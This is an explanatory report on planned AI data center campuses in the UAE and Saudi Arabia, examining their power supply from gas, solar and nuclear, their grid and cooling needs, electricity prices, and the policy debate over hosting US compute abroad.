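# Cheap Gulf energy and the debate over building US AI computing abroad

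## The Gulf campuses and what the debate is about

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) intend to host some of the largest data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) outside the United States. G42 leads the work in the UAE and Humain leads it in Saudi Arabia. Both companies have close ties to the state, rely on American chips, and want American AI companies as customers. For the most advanced chips they need an export licence, which is the US government's permission to ship controlled chips to a given foreign buyer. Together their plans total more than 11 gigawatts of electric power, but only a small part of that has reached construction.

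The Gulf states offer gas, strong sun, empty land and large sovereign funds, while many American developers wait years for a grid connection. The US government has backed the Gulf campuses since May 2025. Opponents object that the chips, and the AI models running on them, would be in countries whose governments have their own interests, and within range of Iranian missiles and drones, which damaged three Amazon data centers in March 2026.

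### Power, computing and location

An AI data center is a warehouse full of specialized chips. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove, so the electrical supply limits how many chips a building can hold. Builders therefore usually quote capacity in kilowatts or megawatts, according to The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper. A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, compares the electricity consumption of the biggest sites to that of small cities in *AI data centers*.

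"Compute" is the capacity for training and running AI models. Megawatts measure it only roughly, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* forecasts that the first 200 MW of the Emirati project will have the capacity of 253,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip commonly used as a yardstick, and that the full 1,000 MW will have the capacity of about 2 million. On those figures, the last 800 MW would hold some 75 percent more compute per megawatt than the first 200, while the cost per megawatt would stay close to $38 million.

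A megawatt measures the rate at which a site uses energy, so its total consumption depends on how long it runs. One gigawatt running all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours. All Saudi data centers together used 2.8 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 0.85 percent of the country's electricity, according to a study by Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues for the Saudi energy institute KAPSARC. Developers' announcements often don't specify whether a power figure covers only the computers or the whole facility. The computers' share is called IT power, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* is designed to estimate. The whole facility needs more, for chillers, pumps and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the facility's total power divided by its IT power, so a site with 1,000 MW of computers and a PUE of 1.3 needs 1,300 MW from its supplier.

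Training produces a model, which is stored as a very large file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies that file has the model. During training, thousands of chips work on a single job for weeks or months and constantly exchange intermediate results, so developers prefer to keep them in one place or in a few closely linked ones. Inference runs the finished model for users. Each request uses only a few chips, so a developer can spread the work over many sites. A site near the users answers slightly sooner, but the gain is small for most purposes because light in an optical fiber covers 3,200 km in about 16 milliseconds, while a chatbot takes seconds to give a long answer. Both training and inference need the weights on the machines, so a data center that only serves users still holds a copy worth stealing.

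Chips can be flown in and data sent by undersea cable, but several hundred megawatts of electricity require lines, substations and often a new power plant. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and a grid connection can easily take longer. Developers therefore care about time to power, the time from a project's approval until its chips run on electricity. Some shorten it with behind-the-meter power, which is generated at the data center itself and doesn't have to wait for the grid. They also want firm power, electricity available at every hour, because such expensive chips earn nothing while idle. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI was looking for space to lease in Saudi Arabia, partly because of lower electricity costs, according to RCR Wireless' *Elon Musk's xAI eyes data center expansion in Saudi Arabia*.

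### The UAE-US AI Campus

President Donald Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), described a 10-square-mile site with 5 GW of capacity, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The department said the compute was for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon) and approved cloud providers.

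A week later six companies announced the first project inside the campus, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE. The name comes from Stargate, the joint venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank build data centers in the United States. The Emirati president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, in *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), set out the division of labor:

- G42 builds the cluster. Its subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is the developer, as The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported.
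- OpenAI and Oracle operate it.
- Nvidia supplies the chips, in its GB300 systems, and Cisco the networking and security.
- SoftBank is a partner without a stated task.

Epoch AI thinks that G42 likely owns the chips and that OpenAI is the user. If so, an American company will run its models on machines owned by an Emirati company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Reuters put the price of the cluster at $30 billion (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026), while Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion. In exchange for access to American technology, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites.

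The campus is far too big for the UAE's own needs. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, suggested thinking of 1 MW as enough to run a mid-sized national-language model for an entire country, according to *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. This is a loose rule of thumb, and heavy users of AI agents would need more power than it implies, but the UAE has only about 11 million people and plans 5,000 MW. Most of the capacity would have to serve customers elsewhere. The Department of Commerce pointed out that nearly half of humanity lives within 3,200 km of the UAE, which suggests the campus is meant for inference, or running models for users. But OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described Stargate as a way to build "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world". Frontier compute means the largest clusters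 of advanced chips, which developers use to train as well as run the most capable models. It is not yet clear whether OpenAI will ever train a leading model in Abu Dhabi.

The other 4 GW is much less definite. G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD and others in October 2025, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Since the Iranian attacks, Emirati officials have been redrawing the plan and will probably spread the later phases across the country. At full capacity, the whole project could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

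Stargate UAE was still under construction, with 0 MW running, according to Epoch AI's entry of November 23, 2026. Crews began clearing land in June 2025, and a satellite image from November 16, 2025 shows two buildings partly up. In December 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reported that builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic meters of concrete for the first 200 MW. By June 2026 the expected date had become "before the end of this year", according to *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (TradeArabia, 2026), and in September Reuters still gave 2026 as the opening year.

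The same entry lists both buildings as operational on December 1, 2026, but that date is a projection Epoch AI made from the year-old image and the progress of a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate. As of early December 2026, the first 200 MW is due at any moment, and its start is unconfirmed. G42 said in October 2025 that the full gigawatt would take three more years, while Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028.

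OpenAI already runs models in the UAE. In November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that a pilot project in Abu Dhabi uses them to help officials check food-import applications against government rules, and that the models run on chips in data centers inside the UAE. Those chips are not necessarily at Stargate UAE, since the country has 476 MW of data centers of all kinds in operation, the most in the Gulf, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026).

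### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, is targeting more than 6 GW of data center capacity and says the work is on schedule despite the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's Arabic-language article *Gulf data center projects go ahead despite the risks of war* (2026). It is also seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. Alshehri and colleagues counted 58 data centers in the kingdom in 2024, with a combined IT capacity of 290.5 MW, so Humain's target is about twenty times the country's total capacity that year.

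The UAE began with one campus and one anchor customer, while Saudi Arabia's Humain has several sites and many partners. Subramani (2025), in *Humain kicks off two 100MW AI campuses in Saudi Arabia*, reported that construction had begun in Riyadh and Dammam by September 2025. Each campus was to start with 100 MW, with the first phase due in the second quarter of 2026. It is unclear whether either has opened. The first batch of chips for them was 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, these need about 36 MW, less than a fifth of the two sites' initial 200 MW.

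A third site is at Oxagon, the industrial city of the Neom development on the Red Sea. Humain and the developer DataVolt have started on the first 100 MW there, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Under the original agreement of February 2025, between Neom and DataVolt, 1.5 GW was to be operational by 2028. The partners now expect 100 MW in 2028, as part of a 360 MW phase, and there is no firm date for the full 1.5 GW campus. In August 2026, Humain and the Saudi contractor Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS) expanded a separate project from 50 MW to 250 MW, but engineering and construction of the added capacity had not started, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal*.

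The supply deals are larger than the building sites:

- **Nvidia.** Humain plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States, as Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reported. By the same rule of 2 kilowatts each they would need about 1.2 GW, in two countries. In October 2026 Humain added 84 MW to its arrangements with Nvidia, 50 MW of it for an American customer that it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).
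- **AMD and other chipmakers.** Fortune (2025) described a $10 billion deal for 500 MW of AMD's chips within five years, 200 MW of Qualcomm's from 2026, and a partnership with the startup Groq. Cisco, which makes network equipment, is in a joint venture with AMD and Humain.
- **xAI.** A framework agreement of November 2025 provides for a data center of 500 MW or more, which would be xAI's first major one outside the United States, as Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* reported.
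- **Amazon Web Services (AWS).** Amazon's cloud company appears as a partner in the November 2025 announcement by HUMAIN itself.

Adding these numbers up would be a mistake, because a contract with a chipmaker, a lease with a customer and a plan for a building can all refer to the same megawatts.

### Announced, under construction and running

The table shows where the projects stood in early December 2026. Indented rows are parts of the program above them. Some of the capacities are IT power, and for others the companies did not say what the figure measures.

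| Project | Announced (MW) | Under construction (MW) | Confirmed running (MW) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UAE-US AI Campus** | 5,000 | 200 | 0 | U.S. Department of Commerce; Epoch AI |
| – Stargate UAE | 1,000 | 200, due December 2026 | 0 | Epoch AI |
| **Humain** | more than 6,000 | about 350 | unclear | Al-Eqtisadiah; sum of the rows below |
| – Riyadh and Dammam | 200 at first | 200, due mid-2026 | unclear | Subramani |
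| – Oxagon | 1,500 | 100, due 2028 | 0 | MEED |
| – Project with MIS | 250 | 50 | unclear | MENA Startup Digest |
| – Data center for xAI | 500 or more | unclear | none confirmed | Middle East AI News |

Most of the more than 11 GW of Gulf compute under debate is still only planned. Construction has visibly begun on about 550 MW, or one twentieth. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the latest satellite image behind the Stargate figure is a year old and G42 may have started more buildings since.

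### The two cases

Much of the disagreement is about what would happen to the chips if they didn't go to the Gulf. If American sites had the power to run them, sending chips to Abu Dhabi would leave fewer for places like Texas, but if not, the Gulf campuses would add to the compute that American companies can use. People also disagree over whether the Gulf states would go without chips or buy them from China if Washington refused them.

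Supporters argue that the Gulf states can approve, fuel and connect a site quickly, and that American AI companies are too short of power to turn that down. The hosts also bring money. The UAE has promised to invest in American data centers alongside its own, and Gulf funds are reportedly discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. Supporters also argue that a country that builds its AI industry on Nvidia chips and OpenAI models depends on American suppliers and has a reason to accept American conditions, while an American refusal would give China's Huawei a rich customer. The Department of Commerce presents the campus as a platform from which American cloud companies can reach users across Asia, Africa and the Middle East, under rules that restrict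 who gets access and guard against diversion. Diversion is the movement of chips, or of access to them, from the approved user to a forbidden one.

Critics doubt that such rules will hold for the life of the campuses. Someone with access to the site could copy model weights, and a Chinese company might use a front company to rent chips it is not allowed to buy. Fortune noted that Saudi Arabia has agreements with China on the transfer of defense technology, and that the state oil company Aramco has been open about using models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Critics also worry that once American companies rely on several gigawatts in the Gulf, the host state (the country where a data center stands) will gain bargaining power, since it controls the land, the electricity and, through G42 or Humain, quite possibly the chips. The campuses also face physical danger. Stargate UAE stands near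 Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted, and in April 2026 Iran's armed forces named the project as a possible target. Finally, a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $30 billion or more to build and equip, and critics would rather see the construction work, tax revenue and new power plants in the United States, where a shortage of electricity might then push someone to fix the grid.

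## How Gulf gas, solar and nuclear plants would power an AI campus

Running at its full 5 GW all year, the UAE-US AI Campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. Saudi Arabia consumed 333 TWh in 2024, according to Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Energy*, so a campus of that size there would add 13 percent to national demand. Zanon estimates that the campus would use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current demand, which implies a national total of about 175 TWh. If the 5 GW describes the computers alone, a PUE of 1.3 would raise the campus's consumption to 57 TWh.

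An AI campus uses nearly as much power at night as at noon, so the host states have to supply electricity around the clock. Solar is their cheapest source, but it needs storage or backup to supply power at night. Gas plants can run day and night, and they already generate much of the electricity in both countries.

### What the Gulf states charge for gas

Saudi Arabia generated 54 percent of its electricity from gas in 2024, 44 percent from oil and 2 percent from solar and wind, according to the data firm Enerdata. MEED's *Adnoc and Ewec sign $10bn gas supply deal* (2025) reported that gas plants made up about 67 percent of Abu Dhabi's generating capacity in early 2025, nuclear 19 percent and renewables 12 percent.

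The Saudi government sets the domestic gas price and collects it through Aramco, the state oil company. In January 2025 it raised the price from $1.75 to $2.15 per million British thermal units (MMBtu), the amount of gas that releases about 293 kWh of heat. This was the second increase in two years; before those two, the price had not risen since 2016, according to S&P Global (2025). Al-Jubran (2025), in *The Potential Impacts of Feedstock Price Hikes on Petrochemical & Cement Sectors*, expected another increase of 10 to 20 percent in the following year and eventually a link to a market benchmark. The price was still $2.15 in April 2026, according to Intratec's *Track Natural Gas Prices* (2026). Petrochemical and cement companies pay this rate. The calculations below assume that power plants do too, though they may well have a separate price.

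Emirati gas prices are harder to find. The state company ADNOC Gas sells gas to EWEC, the only buyer and supplier of electricity in Abu Dhabi, under a ten-year contract worth $10 billion. Because the volume is flexible, the total doesn't give a price per MMBtu. The UAE also imports gas from Qatar through the Dolphin pipeline. According to S&P Global (2020), these imports came to 2 billion cubic feet a day in 2020, nearly a third of the country's supply, and the agreement runs until 2032.

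The Qatari gas was very cheap when its price last became public. Emirati utilities paid $1.25 per MMBtu in about 2008, against an international average of about $12, according to MEED's *UAE purchases gas from Dolphin pipeline at reduced rate*. Some years later, The National reported a price of $1.30 while Japan was paying as much as $17, and thought a new deal would be unlikely without a large price increase. These figures are old, but they explain how the UAE came to have cheap gas power while importing so much of its gas.

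A gas plant built for the campus today would still be running long after the Dolphin agreement ends. The UAE wants to be self-sufficient in gas by 2030, according to Mills (2025). But Wood Mackenzie's *An ADNOC trilogy* describes its remaining resources as "neither easy nor cheap to develop", since they include shale and very sour gas (high in toxic hydrogen sulfide). The gas that a 5 GW campus burns in the 2030s will probably cost more to obtain than the gas Emirati plants burn now.

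### Gas power at domestic and world prices

Most new gas plants that run around the clock are combined-cycle plants. A gas turbine drives one generator, and its hot exhaust makes steam that drives another, so the plant turns more than half of the fuel's energy into electricity. A typical plant burns 6.5 MMBtu of gas per megawatt-hour, so at $2.15 per MMBtu the fuel costs 1.4 cents per kWh.

The plant also has to be paid for. A recent Saudi contract for the 1,179 MW extension of the Rabigh 1 plant is worth $1.42 billion, according to MEED's *Adnoc Gas expects Habshan to hit full capacity in 2027*. If that is roughly the cost of the plant, it comes to $1,200 per kilowatt. Spread over 25 years at an 8 percent return, with the plant running 85 percent of the time, this adds 1.5 cents per kWh. Staff and maintenance add another half a cent, bringing the cost without fuel to about 2 cents. The table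 adds this to the cost of fuel at five gas prices.

| Gas price per MMBtu | Where the price comes from | Fuel per kWh | Total per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.15 | Saudi industrial price | 1.4 cents | 3.4 cents |
| $2.52 | US average from 2023 to early 2025 | 1.6 cents | 3.6 cents |
| $4.10 | US price in January 2025 | 2.7 cents | 4.7 cents |
| $5.31 | World average wholesale price in 2025 | 3.5 cents | 5.5 cents |
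| $9.00 | Estimated long-run value of extra Saudi gas | 5.9 cents | 7.9 cents |

The US prices are Al-Jubran's figures for Henry Hub, the main American trading point. At the average of $2.52, an identical plant in the United States would produce power for only 0.2 cents more than one in Saudi Arabia. In 2025, American wholesale gas was cheaper than gas in some Middle Eastern countries, according to the International Gas Union's *2026 Wholesale Gas Price Survey* (2026). So gas gives the Gulf a large cost advantage over Europe or Japan, but a small and unreliable one over Texas.

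The world average of $5.31, also from IGU, covers everything from regulated domestic sales to imports of liquefied natural gas (LNG). The $9 figure is a KAPSARC estimate, cited in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Defining and balancing energy sovereignty with national needs*, of what one more unit of gas would be worth to Saudi Arabia in the long run if the country imported no LNG. With gas valued at $9, power from a combined-cycle plant costs 7.9 cents per kWh, compared with 3.4 cents at the domestic gas price. The 4.5-cent difference is the result of government policy.

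A gigawatt of constant demand takes about 57 million MMBtu of gas a year. That gas costs about $120 million at the Saudi industrial price and is worth about $510 million at $9 per MMBtu. The government would give up about $390 million a year for each gigawatt it supplied at the low price. This opportunity cost is what a country forgoes by burning the gas at home, or pays to replace it.

#### Saudi oil in power plants

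Saudi Arabia doesn't export gas, so the opportunity cost of its power comes mainly from burning oil it could otherwise export. The kingdom burned an average of 991,000 barrels a day of crude and fuel oil for power in 2025, according to Reuters' *Saudi Arabia Turns to Fuel Oil for Power as Gas Supply Tightens*, and that was a low. The Center on Global Energy Policy puts the cost of burning crude at the equivalent of $10 to $12 per MMBtu. At that price, the fuel alone costs 10 to 12 cents per kWh in an older steam plant, which converts only about a third of the heat into electricity.

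The government wants to replace this oil by building a power system split evenly between gas and low-carbon sources. That would cut oil use in power plants by more than 1 million barrels a day and free more crude for export, according to PE Media Network. Partly for this purpose, Aramco is expanding its gas production capacity by about 80 percent between 2021 and 2030. But gas used to power a new data center can't replace oil in an old power plant. If a gigawatt of AI demand delays the replacement of a gigawatt of oil-fired steam plants, the kingdom burns roughly 40,000 more barrels a day, or about $1 billion a year in lost exports at $70 a barrel.

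The 2026 war made the trade-off worse, because shut oilfields also stopped producing the gas that comes up with the oil. Saudi imports of fuel oil, much of it for power and desalination plants, reached about 360,000 barrels a day in April, up 86 percent from a year earlier.

#### Emirati gas exports

The UAE both imports and exports gas. Its new LNG plant at Ruwais will need 1.3 billion cubic feet a day from late 2028, according to Mills. A 5 GW campus running entirely on gas would use about 0.75 billion cubic feet a day, more than half as much. By keeping that gas at home, the UAE would lose the export price minus the cost of liquefying and shipping the gas, so a price quoted in Tokyo overstates the loss.

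Gas that can't be exported has a much lower opportunity cost. The disruption in the Strait of Hormuz removed close to 20 percent of the world's LNG supply starting in March 2026 and sent prices up sharply, according to the IEA's *Middle East crisis disrupts international natural gas markets*. But Semafor's *Domestic market lifts ADNOC Gas amid export decline* (2026) reported in August that ADNOC Gas had exported little LNG since late February and was relying on domestic customers. While a blockade lasts, a data center in Abu Dhabi is a useful buyer for gas that would otherwise go unsold. Once tankers can sail freely, the data center competes with foreign buyers for that gas again.

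Supporters could also argue that selling computing is another way to export gas, perhaps a more profitable one. That's plausible when the state owns the campus and keeps the rent. Aramco, which sells the Saudi gas, has owned 49 percent of Humain since November 1, 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), so cheap fuel for Humain mostly moves money between state companies. But if Humain passes the saving on in lower rents, its foreign tenants get part of what the state gave up.

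### Solar panels, batteries and a constant gigawatt

Saudi solar auctions have produced some of the lowest electricity prices on record. The Al Shuaibah project sells power at about 1.04 cents per kWh, and the lowest price in the fifth national round, which covered 3.7 GW, was about 1.3 cents, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). A state company signs the contracts as the single buyer, and this guaranteed customer lets developers borrow cheaply, which matters a great deal for solar because almost all of its cost is upfront.

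These prices cover electricity only while the panels are producing it. A data center that bought solar at 1.3 cents would still need gas plants able to carry its whole load after sunset, and would pay for those plants even when they sat idle at noon.

The simplest way to combine solar and gas is to run the gas plants less when the sun shines. Suppose solar at 1.3 cents per kWh supplies a third of a campus's electricity in place of gas. If gas costs $2.15, the saved fuel is worth 1.4 cents per kWh and the combined cost stays at about 3.4 cents. If gas is worth $9, the saved fuel is worth 5.9 cents and the combined cost falls from 7.9 to 6.3 cents. A government that counts the gas at its full value therefore has a strong reason to build panels, while a plant operator that pays only the domestic price has almost none.

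Batteries can replace most of the gas at night. A campus drawing a constant 1 GW uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. On an average day in Abu Dhabi, solar panels can power it directly for about 10 hours, leaving 14 GWh for the batteries to deliver. Batteries lose roughly 12 percent of the energy that goes through them, so they must take in about 16 GWh. The panels must therefore produce 26 GWh a day, including the 10 GWh used directly. One gigawatt of panels there yields about 5 GWh a day, averaged over the year, so the campus needs 5.2 GW of panels. Its batteries must hold more than 14 GWh because operators avoid emptying them completely and the cells lose capacity as they age.

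The Emirati state company Masdar is building a round-the-clock solar project in Abu Dhabi with EWEC, using 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries to supply a constant 1 GW. The partners broke ground in October 2025 and aim to start operations in 2027. In July 2026 Masdar secured $5.1 billion from 13 banks toward the total cost of $6.1 billion, according to Enerdata's *Masdar reaches FID on USD5bn Round-the-Clock renewable project in the UAE* (2026). The Chinese companies BYD and Sungrow are supplying the batteries, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Masdar reaches financial close on ‘round-the-clock’ hybrid solar project with 19GWh BESS*. Executives of both partners have linked the project to AI, but the partners have not announced a contract to supply a data center.

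Masdar advertises a "globally competitive tariff" without giving a number, but the project's $6.1 billion cost allows a rough estimate. Spread over 25 years at 8 percent, it comes to about $570 million a year, or 6.5 cents per kWh for a constant gigawatt. Upkeep and replacement batteries would raise that to 7 cents or somewhat more. At a 5 percent return, the total would be around 5.5 cents. Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run close to 24/365* put the cost at about 10 cents per kWh for 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries in very sunny places. It used average global costs from 2024, after cheaper batteries had cut the cost of such systems by 22 percent in a year.

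At 7 cents, round-the-clock solar costs nearly seven times the best solar auction price and twice as much as gas power at the Saudi domestic price. It becomes cheaper than gas power once the gas is worth more than about $7.70 per MMBtu. If gas is worth $9, as KAPSARC estimates, the Saudi state would do better to build panels and batteries than to burn extra gas for a data center. But gas power is still cheaper for anyone who pays the domestic gas price of $2.15.

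An early project description in MEED Projects' *EWEC/Masdar* (2025) also limited the promise of round-the-clock supply to between April and October. Winter days are shorter, so the batteries have less solar power to store and a longer night to cover. This suits Abu Dhabi's grid, which needs the most power in summer and has spare gas capacity in winter. But a data center uses just as much power in January, so it would then need some from those gas plants. Supplying all 5 GW of the campus this way would take five such projects, with 26 GW of panels and 95 GWh of batteries, at a cost of about $30 billion. The batteries would have about twice the capacity of Saudi Arabia's national storage target of 48 GWh.

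### The Barakah nuclear plant

The Barakah nuclear plant, on the coast west of Abu Dhabi city, has four reactors with a combined capacity of 5.6 GW. They produce about 40 TWh a year, around a quarter of the UAE's electricity. Nuclear power is very well suited to a data center because the reactors run day and night in every season, and it is part of the campus's planned supply.

But Emirati homes and industries already use Barakah's electricity. If EWEC assigned some of it to the campus, those customers would need replacement power, most likely from gas plants. The campus could then report lower emissions while the country burned as much extra gas as it would have without the reassignment. At 5 GW, the campus would use slightly more than Barakah's entire output. New reactors could add supply, but the first one at Barakah took eight years from the start of construction to its connection to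 the grid, so one ordered now would probably arrive in the mid-2030s.

### Summer peaks, lines and substations

Air conditioning dominates electricity demand in the Gulf. Saudi demand climbs from April and peaks in August, and utilities need enough plants to meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year. A data center adds its full load to that peak, when the capacity that is spare in winter is already in use. In winter, the data center helps pay for the plants by buying power they would otherwise not sell.

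Abu Dhabi is already expanding its grid for reasons other than the AI campus. *Tested by war, Abu Dhabi charts its energy and water future* (Warner, 2026) reports that electricity use in the emirate has reached a record and that the government has earmarked almost $82 billion over ten years to expand the grid and make it greener. *Abu Dhabi’s power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (Rahman, 2026) reports that capacity is due to reach 50 GW. The whole AI campus would use a tenth of that, but developers want the power many years before 2050.

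Delivering power to an AI campus may be harder than generating it. The limit is often whether the grid can supply a particular place, according to an analysis in MEES, an energy newsletter. A large campus needs high-voltage lines with approved routes, new substations, and enough spare equipment to keep it connected if any one line or transformer fails. Several campuses in one area can overload the local lines even when the country has spare generating capacity. About 60 percent of Saudi Electricity Company's capital spending in the first nine months of 2025 went to the grid. The kingdom plans to extend its transmission lines from 96,496 km in 2024 to 160,000 km by 2030 and to add more than 400 substations, according to Alshehri and colleagues.

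Power can arrive late even when approvals are quick and capital is plentiful. Paul Bloch, co-founder of DDN, which sells data storage to G42, told Semafor that getting "enough power", suitable buildings, skilled people and chips had all caused delays in the UAE. He has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problems of projects his company supplies.

The MEES analysis proposed that utilities handle the summer peak more cheaply by connecting data centers on the condition that they reduce their load when power is short. Developers can pause some training and other work that isn't urgent. If a 1 GW campus cut its load by 200 MW on the worst August afternoons, the utility could do without a medium-sized power plant that it would need for only a few days a year. The operator would lose some use of very expensive chips, so it would want something in return, such as an earlier connection.

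### Cooling and water

A campus needs more electricity in a hot climate. Existing Saudi data centers have a PUE of 1.5 to 1.8, according to Alshehri and colleagues, against about 1.1 for AI data centers in cool climates. A gigawatt of computers would draw at least 1.5 GW from the grid at the existing Saudi PUE and about 1.1 GW in a cool climate. New campuses should have a lower PUE because liquid cooling removes heat from AI chips more efficiently than air. Infra, the Saudi state infrastructure fund, asks the data centers it finances to aim for a PUE of 1.4 or lower.

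The annual average also understates the problem in August. Chillers use the most power on the hottest afternoons, when the rest of the country is running its air conditioners and gas turbines produce less than their rated power because hot air is thinner. The utility has to size the connection, and the generating capacity that supplies it, for those hours.

Cooling a data center by evaporating water saves electricity, but the Gulf states have to make much of their fresh water from the sea. Alshehri and colleagues write that even a small 1 MW data center can use as much as 25.5 million liters of water, which is normally an annual figure. At that rate, a 1 GW campus would need about 70,000 cubic meters a day. Modern desalination takes 3 to 4 kWh per cubic meter, so producing the water would take only about 1 percent as much electricity as the campus uses. Building the desalination plants and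 pipelines is a larger obstacle than supplying the energy, especially for an inland site such as Riyadh. Developers can avoid most of the water use with closed cooling loops and dry coolers, but this raises their electricity bills in summer.

### How much power Saudi data centers may need

Alshehri and colleagues modeled Saudi data center demand in 2030 under several assumptions about growth. The low case includes no major AI expansion. The middle case adds AI projects that were in permitting or early construction, and the high case assumes that developers finish every announced AI megaproject by 2030. No case assumes that the computers always run at full load.

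| Growth by 2030 | Installed capacity | Annual electricity use | With more efficient cooling and design | Share of national demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 1,050 MW | 10.2 TWh | not given | 2.8% |
| Middle | 2,000 MW | 20.2 TWh | 17.6 TWh | about 5.5% |
| High | 4,100 MW | 42.2 TWh | 36.8 TWh | 11.6% |

The study, published in December 2025, before the war, called its low case a credible and conservative basis for planning. Events since then support that caution. For example, the study projected 300 MW at Oxagon in 2028, but the developers now expect 100 MW. Humain's current goal of 3 GW by 2030 would put Saudi Arabia close to the high case, but construction is visible on only about 350 MW, so even the middle case looks ambitious.

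Emissions would depend heavily on the source of the electricity. The high case would produce 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year with the 2022 mix of oil and gas, or 7.7 million if the government met its target of half renewables. The share of solar and wind was still only 2 percent in 2024.

On November 8, 2026, Humain signed two loans with Infra, Nexithon Technologies reported. One provides up to SAR 1.4 billion ($373 million) for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could serve 1 GW of computers. The other provides up to SAR 1.1 billion ($293 million) for chips, enough for about 25 MW. Neither party has disclosed how much Humain has drawn.

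Those sums work out at roughly $370,000 per megawatt for the grid connection and $11.7 million per megawatt for the chips. Because connections cost so much less than chips and take so long to build, it makes sense to start on them before customers have signed. If the customers never come, the loss on the connections is small. Power plants put more money at risk. Strategy&'s *The gigawatt bubble* (2026) estimates that each idle gigawatt of data centers could leave up to $2 billion of power infrastructure unused. Humain's loan covers the grid connection, so someone else will have to pay for the power plants.

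### What large users pay

The published Saudi tariffs are 18 halalas per kWh (4.8 cents) for cloud computing and 20 halalas (5.3 cents) for industry. Alshehri and colleagues use the cloud tariff in their calculations but note that the government has not yet decided what data centers will pay. In *The Landlord Question*, Marks compares these rates with a US industrial average of about 9 cents, which makes Saudi electricity little more than half the price.

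The comparison overstates Saudi Arabia's advantage for two reasons. First, data centers in hot places need more electricity for cooling. At 4.8 cents and a PUE of 1.5, a Saudi operator pays 7.2 cents per kWh of computing, while an operator in a cool part of the United States pays 9.9 cents at a PUE of 1.1. This reduces the saving from 47 to 27 percent. Second, electricity costs less than the US average in the states where developers prefer to build. Industrial users in Texas have paid around 6 cents in recent years, which at a PUE of 1.2 comes to about 7.2 cents per kWh of computing, the same as in Saudi Arabia.

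An AI campus in the UAE privately agrees its electricity price with a state utility. The country has no open wholesale market, and large consumers such as data centers sign long-term contracts with EWEC in Abu Dhabi or its counterpart in Dubai, according to the lawyers Hundt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) in the UAE chapter of the Chambers guide. Ordinary customers pay published tariffs, but Stargate UAE's price can't be inferred from them. American developers often negotiate their own contracts too, so a fair comparison would need figures that neither side publishes.

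Saudi Arabia could probably supply a new data center at 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour without losing money if its power plants get gas at $2.15 per million Btu. Generation would cost 3.4 cents, which leaves 1.4 cents for the grid. With gas at $9, delivered power would cost about 9.3 cents, slightly more than the American industrial average.

Marks argues that the state can easily absorb such a gap while data centers use 1 percent of national electricity, but that it may strain the budget at 11 percent. In the high case of 42.2 TWh, a gap of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour would come to about $1.9 billion a year. This is around half a percent of Saudi government spending, so the kingdom could afford it if it considered the campuses worth the money. The expense would be harder to defend in a year of low oil revenue, or if households had to pay more for electricity while foreign AI companies kept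 a low rate. The government could then raise the data centers' tariff after operators that came for cheap power had already put their buildings and chips in the country.

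## What cheap electricity is worth to an AI data center

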